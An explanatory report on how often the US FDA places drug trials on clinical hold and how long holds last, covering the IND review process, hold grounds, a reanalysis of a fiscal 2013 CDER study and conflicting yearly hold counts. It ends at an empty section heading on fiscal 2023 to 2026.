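# How often FDA puts drug trials on clinical hold and how long the holds last

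## The thirty-day review, the hold order and the thirty-day reply

A clinical hold is an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a proposed drug trial may not start or that a running trial must stop. FDA has this power because US law forbids shipping an unapproved drug across state lines, so a trial needs an exemption. The request for this exemption is called an investigational new drug application (IND), and it describes the drug's chemistry and manufacture, the results of animal studies and the plan for the trial. The sponsor is the person or organization responsible for the trial, such as a drug company, a university or a single doctor.

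After sending FDA the first investigational new drug application (IND) for a drug, the sponsor must wait thirty days. If FDA raises no objection in that time, the trial may begin. If FDA orders a hold, the trial cannot begin until FDA lifts it, and no law sets a deadline for doing so. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) handles most drugs, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) handles biological products, including cell and gene therapies.

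Congress wrote the procedure into section 505(i) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1997, through the FDA Modernization Act. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998), the rule that followed, described the change as codifying several procedures already in the agency's regulations. The change also added a deadline for FDA to answer a sponsor who asks it to lift a hold. The regulations are in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), in sections 312.40, on the start of an IND, and 312.42, on holds. CDER and CBER each also have a staff manual.

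### The first thirty days

Under the statute, as published on govinfo, a trial "may begin 30 days after" the government receives the sponsor's submission, unless a hold is imposed. Section 312.40(b) of the regulations, as published in the eCFR, has the same rule and also allows FDA to let the trial start sooner by notifying the sponsor. FDA need not send any approval, so an investigational new drug application (IND) would take effect after thirty days even if nobody at the agency had opened it.

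Under FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2026), the CBER manual in force since January 2026, staff aim to ask the sponsor for missing information by day 21, "as resources allow". They must bring a recommendation to the responsible director at least two business days before the thirty-day deadline. If day thirty falls on a weekend, they must contact the sponsor on the Friday before. A sponsor who receives a question on day 21 has roughly a week to answer it.

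Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, FDA must try to settle a problem with the sponsor before it orders a hold. In October 2000 guidance, FDA reported that discussion can resolve most potential holds, particularly those over inadequate monitoring of patients. The agency gave no number, but hold rates exclude the problems that FDA found and the sponsor fixed within the thirty days.

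FDA is now trying to move more of this bargaining to before the thirty-day review. On 15 September 2026 it launched the Expedited IND Pilot, which pairs drugmakers with research institutions (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*), and it took sponsors' requests to join until 30 October. Mikhail set out the plan in August, as CBER's acting director, in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*. Sponsors would send in parts of an IND as they finish them, FDA would comment on each, and the thirty-day clock would start only when the last part arrived. FDA would keep its power to impose a hold, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's note on the proposal, *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). Mikhail expects the risk of a hold to fall. If it does, that will be partly because disputes are settled before the clock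 starts, so a lower hold rate will not by itself mean that sponsors waited less.

### Grounds for a hold

Phase 1 trials are the earliest trials of a drug in people and chiefly test its safety. Section 312.42(b)(1) has five grounds on which FDA may hold one:

- The trial exposes people, or would expose them, to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
- The investigators whom the IND names, meaning the people who will run the trial on the ground, lack the training and experience for it.
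- The investigator brochure, the sponsor's summary of the drug for those investigators, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The IND lacks the information that FDA needs to assess the risks.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the trial shuts out men or women with the disease who could have children, because of a possible risk to their fertility or offspring. Exceptions cover, for example, a study relevant to only one sex.

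FDA's 1998 rule listed only the first four.

The fourth ground is the broadest, because it lets FDA stop a trial when the file leaves the danger unclear, even if the agency has not found that the drug is dangerous. FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the agency's public account of the process, gives several examples, such as impurities too poorly defined for reviewers to judge the hazard, or animal data that do not support the dose, route or length of treatment that the sponsor plans for people. Other examples concern the trial plan, such as a proposal to give all participants a product at the same time when it has a high potential for unpredictable acute reactions.

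FDA sorts these examples under product quality, pharmacology and toxicology, and clinical reasons. These categories follow the reviewers' disciplines, so holds in the same category can rest on different legal grounds. An impurity, for instance, may lead to a hold because it poses a significant risk or because FDA has too little information about it. Data on the reasons for holds therefore show which part of the file was deficient, but not how many of the held drugs were unsafe.

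In phases 2 and 3, where sponsors test whether a drug works, FDA may hold a trial on any of the same five grounds or because its plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". The regulation has separate lists of grounds for expanded access (treatment with an unapproved drug outside an ordinary trial), trials not designed to be adequate and well-controlled, and research without the participants' consent.

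FDA applies a different standard when deciding whether a drug can be sold. Its *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), the CDER manual, tells reviewers that at this stage they should generally not raise the kinds of deficiencies that belong in the review of a marketing application.

### The order and the letter

FDA can give the hold order by telephone. The director of the division that reviews the IND makes the decision. At CDER, nobody below a division director or acting division director may impose, keep or lift a hold. At CBER, the Clinical Division Director decides and signs the letters. The order identifies the studies it covers and briefly gives the reason. From here on, a hold's duration means its time to lifting, which runs from this order to FDA's notice that the trial may proceed.

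FDA must send the sponsor a written explanation as soon as possible, and no more than thirty days after imposing the hold. In that letter, CDER must give its specific reasons for the hold and the steps the sponsor has to take. FDA may also comment on matters that are not grounds for the hold, but it must label these as non-hold comments.

If a trial has not begun when FDA places it on hold, nobody may receive the drug. If the trial is running, the sponsor may not give the drug to new participants, and patients already in the study should stop taking it unless FDA specifically lets them continue in the interest of their safety.

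How much time a sponsor loses also depends on whether the hold is full or partial. A full hold covers all the trials under the IND. A partial hold stops only some of them, or part of one protocol (the written plan of a trial). CDER can also let current trials go ahead and block later ones until the sponsor has supplied what FDA wants. *Responding to a Clinical Hold*, an explainer from the National Institutes of Health, gives the example of a study that keeps dosing its enrolled patients but stops enrolling new ones. A partial hold on a future trial might last a year without delaying anything the sponsor was ready to do, so figures that combine full and partial holds are a poor guide to lost time.

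### The sponsor's response

The regulation sets no deadline for the sponsor to address the problems that led to a hold. Doing so may mean correcting a paragraph in the protocol, running a new animal study or changing the manufacturing process.

Sometimes another company has to fix the problem behind a hold. An IND can rely on a master file, a confidential file that a supplier, for example, submits directly to FDA. If the problem is in that file, FDA's CBER staff may tell the sponsor its general subject but must give the details only to the supplier. The sponsor then has to wait for the supplier to amend its file and confirm in a signed letter that it has done so.

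To have a hold lifted, the sponsor asks FDA in writing and sends a complete response, which replies to every issue in the hold letter. (A "complete response letter" is a different document, in which FDA refuses to approve a drug for sale.) Under FDA's manual for CDER, the response must address every deficiency to start FDA's clock, but it doesn't have to resolve them.

If FDA finds the sponsor's response incomplete, its thirty days to reply do not begin. CDER staff have fourteen days to tell the sponsor this and CBER staff have thirty, so a sponsor can lose time without knowing it. If the sponsor adds material later, the 2000 guidance lets the review division either consider it in the time left or start a new thirty-day period. The guidance carries FDA's usual notice that it binds neither the agency nor the public.

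### What FDA owes in thirty days

Until the 1998 rule, the regulations gave FDA no time limit for telling a sponsor that its trial could resume. Under the limit Congress imposed, as quoted in FDA's guidance, a written request to remove a hold "shall receive a decision, in writing", with reasons, within thirty days. Section 312.42(e) is more explicit that the decision can be a refusal, since FDA's response "will either remove or maintain the clinical hold". A refusal on day thirty therefore meets the deadline. CDER can also replace a full hold with a partial one.

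In the quoted passage of the statute, the thirty days run from FDA's receipt of the request, but in the regulation they run from receipt of both the request and the complete response. Read literally, the statute would let a sponsor send a one-line request and expect a decision within thirty days. In practice, FDA considers itself obliged only to tell that sponsor the response is incomplete. The 1998 rule treats the complete response as part of the statutory duty. It cites section 505(i)(2) for that duty, while the guidance cites 505(i)(3)(C). The guidance looks right, because paragraph (2) in the printed Code covers starting a trial.

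If FDA misses its thirty-day deadline for replying to a complete response, the trial stays stopped. Section 312.42(e) bars the sponsor from going ahead, "notwithstanding" the thirty-day limit, until FDA has notified it that the hold is over. The guidance provides only for a telephone call in which staff discuss how far the review has got and what they are doing to finish it. During the first review, by contrast, a trial may go ahead if thirty days pass without word from FDA.

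FDA usually answers complete responses on time. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, through which companies help pay for drug review, FDA aims to answer 90 percent of them within thirty days. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives final figures for fiscal 2024, when FDA answered 263 of 288 responses on time, or 91 percent, and 25 late. Preliminary figures for fiscal 2025 show 239 responses, of which 197 were answered on time, 25 were overdue and 17 were still within their thirty days. Excluding those 17, the on-time rate was 89 percent. These are counts of responses, so a hold that went through two rounds can appear twice, and a prompt refusal to lift a hold counts as on time just as a prompt release does. The figures therefore don't show how long holds last.

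A sponsor who disagrees with the reasons for a hold can ask FDA to reconsider. If all the trials under an IND stay on hold for a year or more, FDA may place the IND on inactive status, either at the sponsor's request or on its own initiative. In the second case, FDA must first notify the sponsor, who has thirty days to argue for keeping the IND active. After five years of inactivity, FDA may propose to terminate the IND. A hold can therefore last longer than a year, and some may never be lifted.

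### Adding up the time to lifting

Each round of a hold has two parts: the time until FDA has a complete response, and the time FDA takes to answer it. If FDA refuses, another round begins. For a hold that FDA lifts after *n* rounds,

**T = (S₁ + R₁) + (S₂ + R₂) + … + (Sₙ + Rₙ)**

T is the number of days until FDA lifts the hold. S₁ is the time from the hold order until FDA receives the sponsor's first complete response, and each later S is the time from FDA's refusal to lift the hold until the next complete response. Each R is the time FDA takes to reply, which should be thirty days or less. The law doesn't limit S or the number of rounds.

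"Working time" is a slightly imprecise name for S, because S can include time spent waiting for FDA. S₁ includes the wait for the hold letter, and any S includes the days before FDA tells a sponsor that its response was incomplete.

In a hypothetical hold, FDA's letter arrives on day 20, the complete response reaches FDA on day 75, and FDA lifts the hold 25 days later, on day 100. If FDA instead refused to lift the hold on day 100, the sponsor then spent 50 days on new data, and FDA took its full thirty days to accept them, the hold would last 180 days.

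| Part of the hold | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| S₁, order to first complete response | 75 days | 75 days |
| R₁, FDA's first reply | 25 days (lifted) | 25 days (maintained) |
| S₂, refusal to second complete response | – | 50 days |
| R₂, FDA's second reply | – | 30 days (lifted) |
| **T, time to lifting** | **100 days** | **180 days** |

FDA met every deadline in both cases. In the longer case, its replies took 55 of the 180 days, so faster replies could have saved at most 55 days. A refusal to lift the hold adds more delay than the reply time alone, because the sponsor then has to do more work, which has no time limit.

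T excludes the initial thirty-day review, which every sponsor goes through, with or without a hold, unless FDA clears the IND early. If FDA ordered the 100-day, one-round hold above on day thirty, a new trial could start 130 days after FDA received the IND.

A hold can last less than sixty days, because the thirty days for FDA's hold letter and the thirty days for its reply to the sponsor are both maximums. People often say that sixty days is the minimum, apparently because they add the two periods together. FDA must send the letter as soon as possible, CDER staff are supposed to discuss the reasons with the sponsor when they impose the hold, and FDA may announce its decision by telephone before the thirty days for its reply are up. If the only fault were a missing safety test in the protocol, FDA could send its letter on day 3, receive a corrected protocol on day 6 and lift the hold on day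 14.

A hold can also last more than sixty days even if FDA meets every deadline. A sponsor who waited the full thirty days for the letter, then spent 180 days on an animal study, and then waited another thirty days for the reply would be on hold for 240 days.

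## New drug applications in fiscal 2013: rate, reasons and duration

The law allows a hold to last from a few days to several years. The best public evidence on how long holds last in practice is a 2016 study by two FDA staff members, Lapteva and Pariser, which covered every initial IND that CDER received in fiscal 2013. FDA put 125 of the 1,410 applications (8.9 percent) on hold in the first thirty days. It lifted 64 of those holds within a year, after a median of 111 days.

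The 111-day figure leaves out the other 61 applications. The median for all held applications was longer, possibly as long as eleven months.

### How Lapteva and Pariser counted

Lapteva and Pariser searched CDER's internal tracking database for INDs with any activity in fiscal 2013 (1 October 2012 to 30 September 2013) and found 10,223, most of them for drug programmes already under way. They kept only the 1,410 that sponsors were submitting for the first time, so their figures do not cover trials that FDA stopped after they had begun.

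They read FDA's hold letter for each held application and sorted the reasons into clinical, toxicology and product quality. They then followed the application for a year from the hold order to see whether it was still on hold, had become active or had been withdrawn by the sponsor. If it became active, they counted the days from the order to the release.

The 125 holds include both full and partial holds, and a partial hold may delay a sponsor little or not at all. Combining the two probably matters less here than it would for trials already under way, because a hold on an initial IND is more likely to be full than partial, according to a Bioprocess Online article on the causes of holds (2023).

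Lapteva and Pariser called their work a pilot study. It describes one year and tests no hypothesis set in advance. They saw no reason to think fiscal 2013 was unusual, because FDA had not recently changed its IND policy, and they cited two studies of CBER applications with similar results. Treating the year as a random sample of similar years gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7.5 to 10.5 percent for the hold rate. The interval accounts for chance, but not for later changes in FDA policy or in the drugs sponsors want to test.

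### Hold rates by disease, sponsor and novelty

The study compares rare diseases, which US law defines as those affecting fewer than 200,000 people in the country, with all others. It also compares commercial INDs with research INDs, which investigators such as university doctors submit.

| Group | Initial INDs | Held in first thirty days | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | 211 | 25 | 11.8% |
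| Other diseases | 1,199 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Commercial sponsors | about half | 60 | about 8.5% |
| Research sponsors | about half | 65 | about 9.2% |
| **All** | **1,410** | **125** | **8.9%** |

Lapteva and Pariser give "hold rates" of 4.3 percent for commercial sponsors and 4.6 percent for research sponsors, but they divided each group's holds by all 1,410 applications instead of by the group's own applications. The two percentages therefore add up to the overall hold rate of 8.9 percent, when they should average about that. Each group submitted about half of the applications, so its actual hold rate was roughly double the published figure.

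The paper's conclusion that the two groups fared alike still stands. Its finding of no substantive difference in hold rates between rare and other diseases is reasonable but less secure. With only 25 holds in the rare-disease group, the gap of 3.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance (a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.1).

Of the 125 held applications, 77 (62 percent) were for drugs with an active ingredient that FDA had never approved, and 48 were for approved ingredients in a new use or formulation. These counts don't show whether FDA held novel drugs at a higher rate, because Lapteva and Pariser sorted only the held applications by novelty. If novel drugs also made up 62 percent of all 1,410 applications, both groups had the same hold rate. Lapteva and Pariser may still be right in suggesting that FDA held more of the novel drugs because less was known about them.

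### Reasons for the holds

Many hold letters gave more than one kind of reason, so the ranking depends on how one counts. Adding the study's figures for rare and other diseases gives these totals:

| Kind of reason | Holds with only this reason | Holds with this reason, alone or with others |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 34 | 67 |
| Product quality | 35 | 60 |
| Toxicology | 17 | 39 |

Another 39 holds had more than one reason. The right-hand column adds up to more than 125 because it counts those holds more than once.

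In their abstract, Lapteva and Pariser rank product quality as the most commonly cited reason, followed by clinical reasons and then toxicology. That order matches the holds with a single reason, where product quality leads by one hold. But when holds with several reasons are included, clinical reasons are more common, appearing in 54 percent of the held applications compared with 48 percent for product quality. This fuller count is more useful to a sponsor trying to anticipate FDA's likely objections, because the sponsor has to answer every objection before FDA will lift the hold.

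The counts also contain a small error. Nine of the rare-disease holds had more than one reason, which requires at least eighteen mentions, but the published totals allow only fifteen. Three more mentions of product quality would bring its total to 63, still below the total for clinical reasons, so an error of that size would not change the order.

#### Product quality

The most common product quality problem was the lack of a proper certificate of analysis, which contributed to 22 of the 60 holds in this group. The certificate records the tests showing that a batch of a drug is what it should be, and without it FDA could not tell what participants would be taking.

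Seven applications lacked all or large parts of the chemistry, manufacturing and controls section. Two did not describe what was in the placebo. Other holds involved problems with the drug's sterility or stability over time, inadequate analysis of the batches meant for the trial, or impurities above accepted limits. Some holds involved problems in suppliers' master files.

#### Toxicology

In most of the 39 holds with a toxicology reason, the animal studies were missing or inadequate. Some sponsors had not tested the drug in the species that international guidance calls for. Others had not followed good laboratory practice, the quality rules for safety studies.

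In about a third of these holds, animal studies had found toxicity too serious to give the drug to people as things stood. A few sponsors had left too small a margin between the dose that seemed safe in animals and the dose planned for people, or had not found a "no observed adverse effect level", the highest dose without harmful effects. If every dose in a study harms the animals, the sponsor has no safe level from which to work out a dose for people.

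According to Lapteva and Pariser, a sponsor might resolve a toxicology hold by running another animal study, adding precautions to the trial, or showing that the drug did not cause the toxic effect. These steps take very different amounts of time, and some toxicity may have no remedy.

#### Clinical reasons

FDA imposed 62 of the 67 holds with a clinical reason (over 92 percent) because the trial plans lacked safeguards, not because of a harm already seen in people. Some plans did not screen participants well enough, or had no systematic way to detect, record and treat side effects. Some lacked stopping rules, which specify when a participant must come off the drug or when the whole study must end. FDA also objected to consent forms that did not properly describe the risks.

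In the other five holds, the sponsor's plan failed to address a known safety problem with the drug's active ingredient or with related drugs. Few such cases are likely among initial INDs, since many of the drugs have never been given to anyone.

FDA pointed to an observed harmful effect in about eighteen of the 125 holds, or one in seven, counting those five and the roughly thirteen over toxicity in animals. Including holds over excessive impurities would add a few more. In most of the rest, FDA objected to missing information or precautions. Such a hold can still prevent serious harm, because a trial without stopping rules is dangerous if the drug turns out to be toxic.

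### Time to lifting

The 64 lifted holds lasted between 32 and 341 days, and the shortest was well under the 60 days that people often give as the minimum. If FDA lifted a 111-day hold after a single round of review and met its 30-day deadline, at least 81 days passed before it had a complete response.

Lapteva and Pariser correctly label the 111 days as a median for applications that became active. It excludes the holds that lasted longest, so it can't serve as the typical length of a hold. For example, if FDA imposed five holds and lifted three, after 40, 111 and 200 days, while the other two were still in force a year later, the median of the three lifted holds would be 111 days. The median of all five would be 200 days, since two holds were shorter and two were longer.

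The same correction applies to the real data. With 125 holds, the median is the time to the 63rd release. FDA lifted 64 holds within the year, the last on day 341, so **the median time to lifting for all held applications was at most 341 days, or about eleven months**. It was at least 111 days and probably much nearer 341, because only one recorded release came after the 63rd. The exact figure depends on how the last few releases were spaced.

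FDA lifted only about 32 of the 125 holds within 111 days, so a newly held application had about a one in four chance of release in that time, not the even chance a reader might infer from the median. Assigning 111 days to every hold would therefore underestimate the average delay.

This calculation counts a withdrawn application as one that FDA never released. That makes sense for a sponsor who wants to know how likely a held trial is to start, but withdrawal can also be a business decision that has little to do with FDA. Leaving out withdrawn applications would lower the median, but it would fall to 111 days only if sponsors had withdrawn all 61 applications that did not become active.

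Rare-disease applications did much better after a hold than others:

| Group | Held | Active within a year | Median time to lifting, all held applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | 25 | 19 (76%) | at most 341 days |
| Other diseases | 100 | 45 (45%) | more than a year |
| **All** | **125** | **64 (51%)** | **111 to 341 days** |

For the other diseases, FDA had lifted fewer than half of the holds after a year. The gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance (the p-value is about 0.006), though 25 holds is a small number and Lapteva and Pariser don't explain the gap. Their statement that most held applications became active within a year is true overall, but it would have been false if FDA had lifted two fewer holds in that time.

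They also conclude that FDA's review does not substantially delay most applications, and here the figures support them. If every application that FDA did not put on hold is counted as active, 1,349 of the 1,410, or about 96 percent, were active within the year.

They also claim that sponsors could avoid many holds by following the available guidance, which is plausible given the reasons in the letters. A sponsor can check for a missing certificate or stopping rule before applying. It is less clear that such faults are quick to fix afterwards. If most were, FDA would probably have lifted far more than 51 percent of the holds within a year. Some sponsors may have lost interest or run out of money. Others may have needed to do missing work, such as testing a batch or running an animal study, rather than just send in a forgotten document.

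### Product quality holds from 2016 to 2021

More recent information comes from an FDA research poster by two students and their mentors at CDER. In *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Quality Deficiencies Responsible for Clinical Holds*, Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues classified the product quality problems in 358 INDs that CDER received between June 2016 and June 2021 and that FDA put on hold. Of these, 147 were commercial INDs and 211 were research INDs.

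A reliable hold rate can't be calculated from the poster's abstract, which gives the number of applications examined only as "over 1000". Dividing 358 by 1,000 gives 36 percent, about four times the rate for fiscal 2013, but CDER received far more than 1,000 applications in the five years. FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts Calendar Year 2020* lists 2,182 for that year alone, and the *Calendar Year 2019* edition lists 1,678. *The New Drug Approval Process* (Lee, 2021), a lawyer's set of slides, gives 1,672 for 2017 and 1,894 for 2018. The 2018 total looks like a misprint, since its two parts, 852 commercial and 742 research INDs, add up to 1,594.

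With that correction, CDER received 7,126 INDs from 2017 to 2020. The 358 held applications would be 5 percent of these, and a smaller share of the INDs received over the whole five-year period, which also includes parts of 2016 and 2021. The hold rate could therefore be 36 percent or below 5 percent, depending on whether the roughly one thousand applications were all the relevant ones or only a selection.

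The numerator is uncertain too. The 358 may be the applications that FDA held at least partly for product quality reasons. If so, the rate of just under 5 percent would be close to that of fiscal 2013, when 60 of 1,410 applications, or 4.3 percent, had such a hold. But the abstract could also mean that 358 was the number of holds of every kind, which the students then checked for quality problems. In that case, the overall hold rate would have fallen by about half since 2013. It is also unclear whether all the holds came in the first thirty days.

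The first reading seems more likely because it fits the earlier study and the poster's subject, but it is too uncertain to support the claim that the rate of product quality holds has stayed the same.

Research INDs account for 59 percent of the holds in the poster, although CDER received fewer research INDs than commercial ones from 2017 to 2020 (3,257 against 3,869). In fiscal 2013, research and commercial sponsors had similar hold rates. University investigators may have more trouble than companies with manufacturing paperwork, or the students may have examined more research applications.

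### The lack of a newer rate

No comparable study of initial INDs at CDER from a later year appears to have come out, so the 8.9 percent figure is more than a decade old. CDER's workload has grown since then. It received 2,068 INDs in 2021 and 1,960 in 2025, according to the *Calendar Year 2021* and *Calendar Year 2025* editions of FDA's table. If FDA still put 8.9 percent on hold, it would have held about 174 of the 2025 applications. The comparison with 2013 is rough, because FDA's tables leave out biosimilars (close copies of approved biological drugs), expanded access and INDs that staff had not yet classified as commercial or research.

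*Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management*, a later FDA analysis, counts 739 INDs that FDA received through 2020 for botanical drugs, which are made from plants and similar natural materials. At the first thirty-day decision, 26 percent of the cancer INDs and 25 percent of the rest went on hold or were withdrawn. These rates are well above 8.9 percent, but they include withdrawals and cover many years of applications for an unusual kind of product, so they are a poor guide to what happens to an ordinary drug.

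FDA's yearly totals of holds are more recent, but they don't separate new applications from trials already under way, so a rise in the total could come from either. Bioprocess Online put the average at 557 a year from 2001 to 2016, over four times the number of holds on initial INDs in fiscal 2013.

Outside researchers can't easily repeat Lapteva and Pariser's work because confidentiality rules bar FDA from publishing the letters they read. The public learns about individual holds from sponsors' disclosures, as Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* noted. Lapteva and Pariser say companies usually issue these disclosures to meet securities rules, not to explain the science. A sample built from press releases would also miss most university sponsors, because they have no shareholders to inform.

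There is also some reason to distrust sponsors' accounts. In 2015, FDA compared its letters refusing to approve drugs for sale with the companies' announcements and found that the companies had left out 85 percent of its concerns about safety and effectiveness (reported in Studna, 2026, *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*). Those letters concern finished drugs, but a company has similar reasons to play down a hold.

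FDA began releasing the refusal letters in 2025, with more than 200 in the first batch, and now publishes them as standing practice. It is also encouraging sponsors to announce that they have filed an IND. The plans that Studna describes do not include releasing hold letters. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, recommends that FDA also acknowledge which products are under investigation, which would be a step toward releasing hold letters later (CSPI, 2026).

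FDA may soon need a newer hold rate to tell whether the Expedited IND Pilot reduces phase 1 holds. Under the pilot, research institutions would check the same three parts of the file that Lapteva and Pariser used to sort the reasons for holds. In its *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (June 2026), FDA asked the public how to measure the pilot's success but gave no current hold rate. It could calculate one from its own database with the method its staff used for fiscal 2013.

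## Yearly totals of holds since 2010

Journalists have obtained several yearly totals of clinical holds from FDA, partly through freedom of information requests, and the totals disagree. For 2022, the CDER and CBER figures add up to 495 holds, while the Wall Street Journal reported 747 for nearly the same period. The totals also cannot be used in place of the 8.9 percent hold rate for initial INDs, because they include holds on trials already under way.

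### The published counts

In 2023, the trade publication Pink Sheet published hold counts for each FDA center. Over twelve years, CDER's yearly total ranged from a low of 198 holds in 2012 to a high of 380 in fiscal 2022. Pink Sheet's 2018 article *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* reported that FDA's holds had risen 36 percent since 2014.

The Wall Street Journal published its analysis in January 2023. The Center for Genetics and Society's website has an excerpt with the main figures.

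| Source | Center | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink Sheet, 2023 | CDER | 2012 (probably fiscal) | Full and partial holds | 198 |
| Pink Sheet, 2023 | CDER | 2018 (probably fiscal) | Full and partial holds | 234 |
| Pink Sheet, 2023 | CDER | Fiscal 2022 | Full and partial holds | 380 (259 full, 121 partial) |
| Pink Sheet, 2023 | CBER | Calendar 2022 | Holds on INDs | 115 |
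| Wall Street Journal, 2023 | FDA | 2012 to 2016, yearly average | Times FDA halted trials | 557 |
| Wall Street Journal, 2023 | FDA | 2017 to 2021, yearly average | Times FDA halted trials | 664 |
| Wall Street Journal, 2023 | FDA | 2022, to mid-December | Times FDA halted trials | 747 |

Later articles misreport the Journal's dates. Medscape's *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* (2024) gives 557 as the average between 2011 and 2016, and Bioprocess Online gives it as the average between 2001 and 2016. The Journal wrote "the previous five years", which means 2012 to 2016. *FDA takes wary approach on trials with cutting-edge drugs*, from Becker's Hospital Review, gives those dates correctly but spreads the 747 holds over 2021 and 2022, although they all fell in 2022. At the same pace, the total for the full year would have been about 780.

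### Why the counts disagree

The gap for 2022 is 252 holds, a third of the Journal's total. Different reporting periods could explain part of it, because CDER's fiscal 2022 ran from October 2021 to September 2022. But fiscal and calendar 2022 share nine months, so to explain the whole gap, CDER would have had to issue at least 252 holds between October and mid-December 2022. At its usual pace, it would have issued about 80.

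CDER's yearly totals include more than holds on new applications. The lowest total between 2011 and 2022 was 198, so CDER must have imposed at least that many holds in fiscal 2013, when only 125 initial INDs went on hold. The Journal's count therefore can't differ from CDER's just because the Journal added holds on running trials. That might explain the difference for CBER, but CBER's totals would have to omit more than twice as many holds as they include.

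Counting letters instead of holds would produce a higher number, since FDA sends another letter each time it refuses to lift a hold. In fiscal 2022, FDA received 344 complete responses from sponsors, according to its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*. Refusals could account for 252 extra letters only if FDA turned down 73 percent of those responses. It would then have lifted about 92 holds in a year when it imposed roughly 495. FDA lifted a much larger share of the holds on initial INDs from fiscal 2013, about half within a year. Repeat letters may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

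The Journal may also have counted trials while the centers counted INDs. One IND can cover several trials, and an average of about 1.5 trials per hold would explain the difference between 495 and 747. Or the Journal's total may include requests to treat single patients that the centers' counts leave out. Both explanations are plausible, but neither can be checked without the data FDA gave the Journal.

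FDA may have imposed about 500 holds in 2022, or about 750. The center counts are better defined, because they separate CDER from CBER and, for CDER, full holds from partial ones, so they are safer to use for statements about either center. The Journal's figures are useful mainly for comparing periods, provided that FDA counted the same way throughout.

### From a total to a rate

A hold rate should be calculated from everything FDA could have put on hold, including both new and older INDs. CDER received roughly 1,500 initial INDs a year in the 2010s. Dividing its 380 holds in fiscal 2022 by 1,500 gives 25 percent, and dividing the Journal's 747 by the same number gives 50 percent. Both rates are wrong because many of the holds were on older INDs, which the 1,500 leaves out.

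CDER had 10,223 INDs with some activity in fiscal 2013. The 380 holds equal 3.7 percent of that number. This is closer to a meaningful rate, but the IND count is nine years older than the hold count, and one IND can go on hold more than once.

CDER's total for fiscal 2013 was between 198 and 380, its twelve-year low and high. Subtracting the 125 holds on initial INDs leaves between 73 and 255 for the other 8,813 active INDs, or **0.8 to 2.9 holds per 100 older INDs**. FDA was therefore at least three times as likely to hold a new application in its first thirty days as to hold an older IND at some point in the year.

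The Journal's totals are less alarming given that thousands of trials are subject to a hold at any time. Ira Loss, an analyst at the investment adviser Washington Analysis, told Medscape that 600 to 700 holds a year was "par for the course" given the number of trials in progress.

### Holds against applications

*Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* reports the Journal's finding that holds rose 66 percent from 2014 to 2021 while applications rose 43 percent. Most of the growth in holds therefore matched the growth in applications. Holds per application rose by 16 percent (1.66 divided by 1.43), or about 2 percent a year.

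Even that modest rise depends on starting in 2014, which probably had unusually few holds. The Journal presented the 747 holds in 2022 as an increase. But if FDA had imposed the five-year average of 557 holds in 2014, growth of 66 percent would have brought the total to about 925 in 2021, and the 2022 figure would have been a steep fall.

FDA's user fee (PDUFA) reports also point to a low in 2014, though they count complete responses from sponsors rather than holds and include both centers. FDA's *FY 2015 PDUFA Performance Report*, its *FY 2020 PDUFA Performance Report* and the report for fiscal 2025 together cover sixteen years.

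| Fiscal year | Responses to holds | Fiscal year | Responses to holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 204 | 2018 | 199 |
| 2011 | 176 | 2019 | 197 |
| 2012 | 178 | 2020 | 261 |
| 2013 | 161 | 2021 | 275 |
| 2014 | 148 | 2022 | 344 |
| 2015 | 161 | 2023 | 282 |
| 2016 | 232 | 2024 | 288 |
| 2017 | 193 | 2025 | 239 (preliminary) |

The 148 responses in 2014 were the fewest in the series. Responses rose 86 percent from then to 2021, but the average for 2017 to 2021 was only 28 percent above the average for 2012 to 2016. The Journal's holds similarly rose 66 percent from 2014 to 2021, but their average rose only 19 percent between the same two five-year periods.

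Applications probably grew by more than 19 percent between those two periods. CDER received an average of 1,839 INDs a year from 2017 to 2021, 30 percent more than the 1,410 it received in fiscal 2013. On this comparison, holds per application fell slightly, though the comparison is rough because it uses a single year for the earlier period and leaves out CBER. Still, the claim that holds have outpaced applications depends too much on which years are compared to be reliable for FDA as a whole.

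The case is stronger for CDER alone. Its holds grew by 18 percent from 2012 to 2018, not much faster than its new INDs. They grew by 62 percent over the next four years, while new INDs were only about 30 percent higher in 2021 than in 2018. It seems that after 2018 either CDER became more willing to impose holds or sponsors' submissions got worse, though fiscal 2022 may have been an exceptional year.

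In the center counts, all of the net growth in holds since 2018 came from CDER. Figures that Pink Sheet obtained from CBER show that the center's holds on cell and gene therapies fell by about half between 2018 and 2022. CBER's total for all products fell by at least a fifth over the same period. The increase is usually linked to cell and gene therapies, however. The Journal made this link, as did the investment bank Jefferies, whose analysis of twelve years of holds found a sharp rise in 2021, according to FDAnews' *Cell & Gene Therapy Fueled Large Surge in Clinical Holds Last Year* (2022).

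Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, gave Pink Sheet an explanation that would fit CDER. He said FDA used to leave questions about whether a drug works until phase 3, but now puts rounds of questions to sponsors as early as the IND stage, often starting on day 29. He also said some trials never come off hold. However, CDER's manual tells reviewers that they generally shouldn't raise questions about whether a drug works that early, and Scheineson, as a lawyer for drug companies, sees the cases that went badly. Peter Marks, then CBER's director, attributed the many holds on cell and gene therapies to more trials, inexperienced sponsors, INDs with key information missing, and CBER's own workload.

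### Fiscal 2023 to 2026 and the staff cuts

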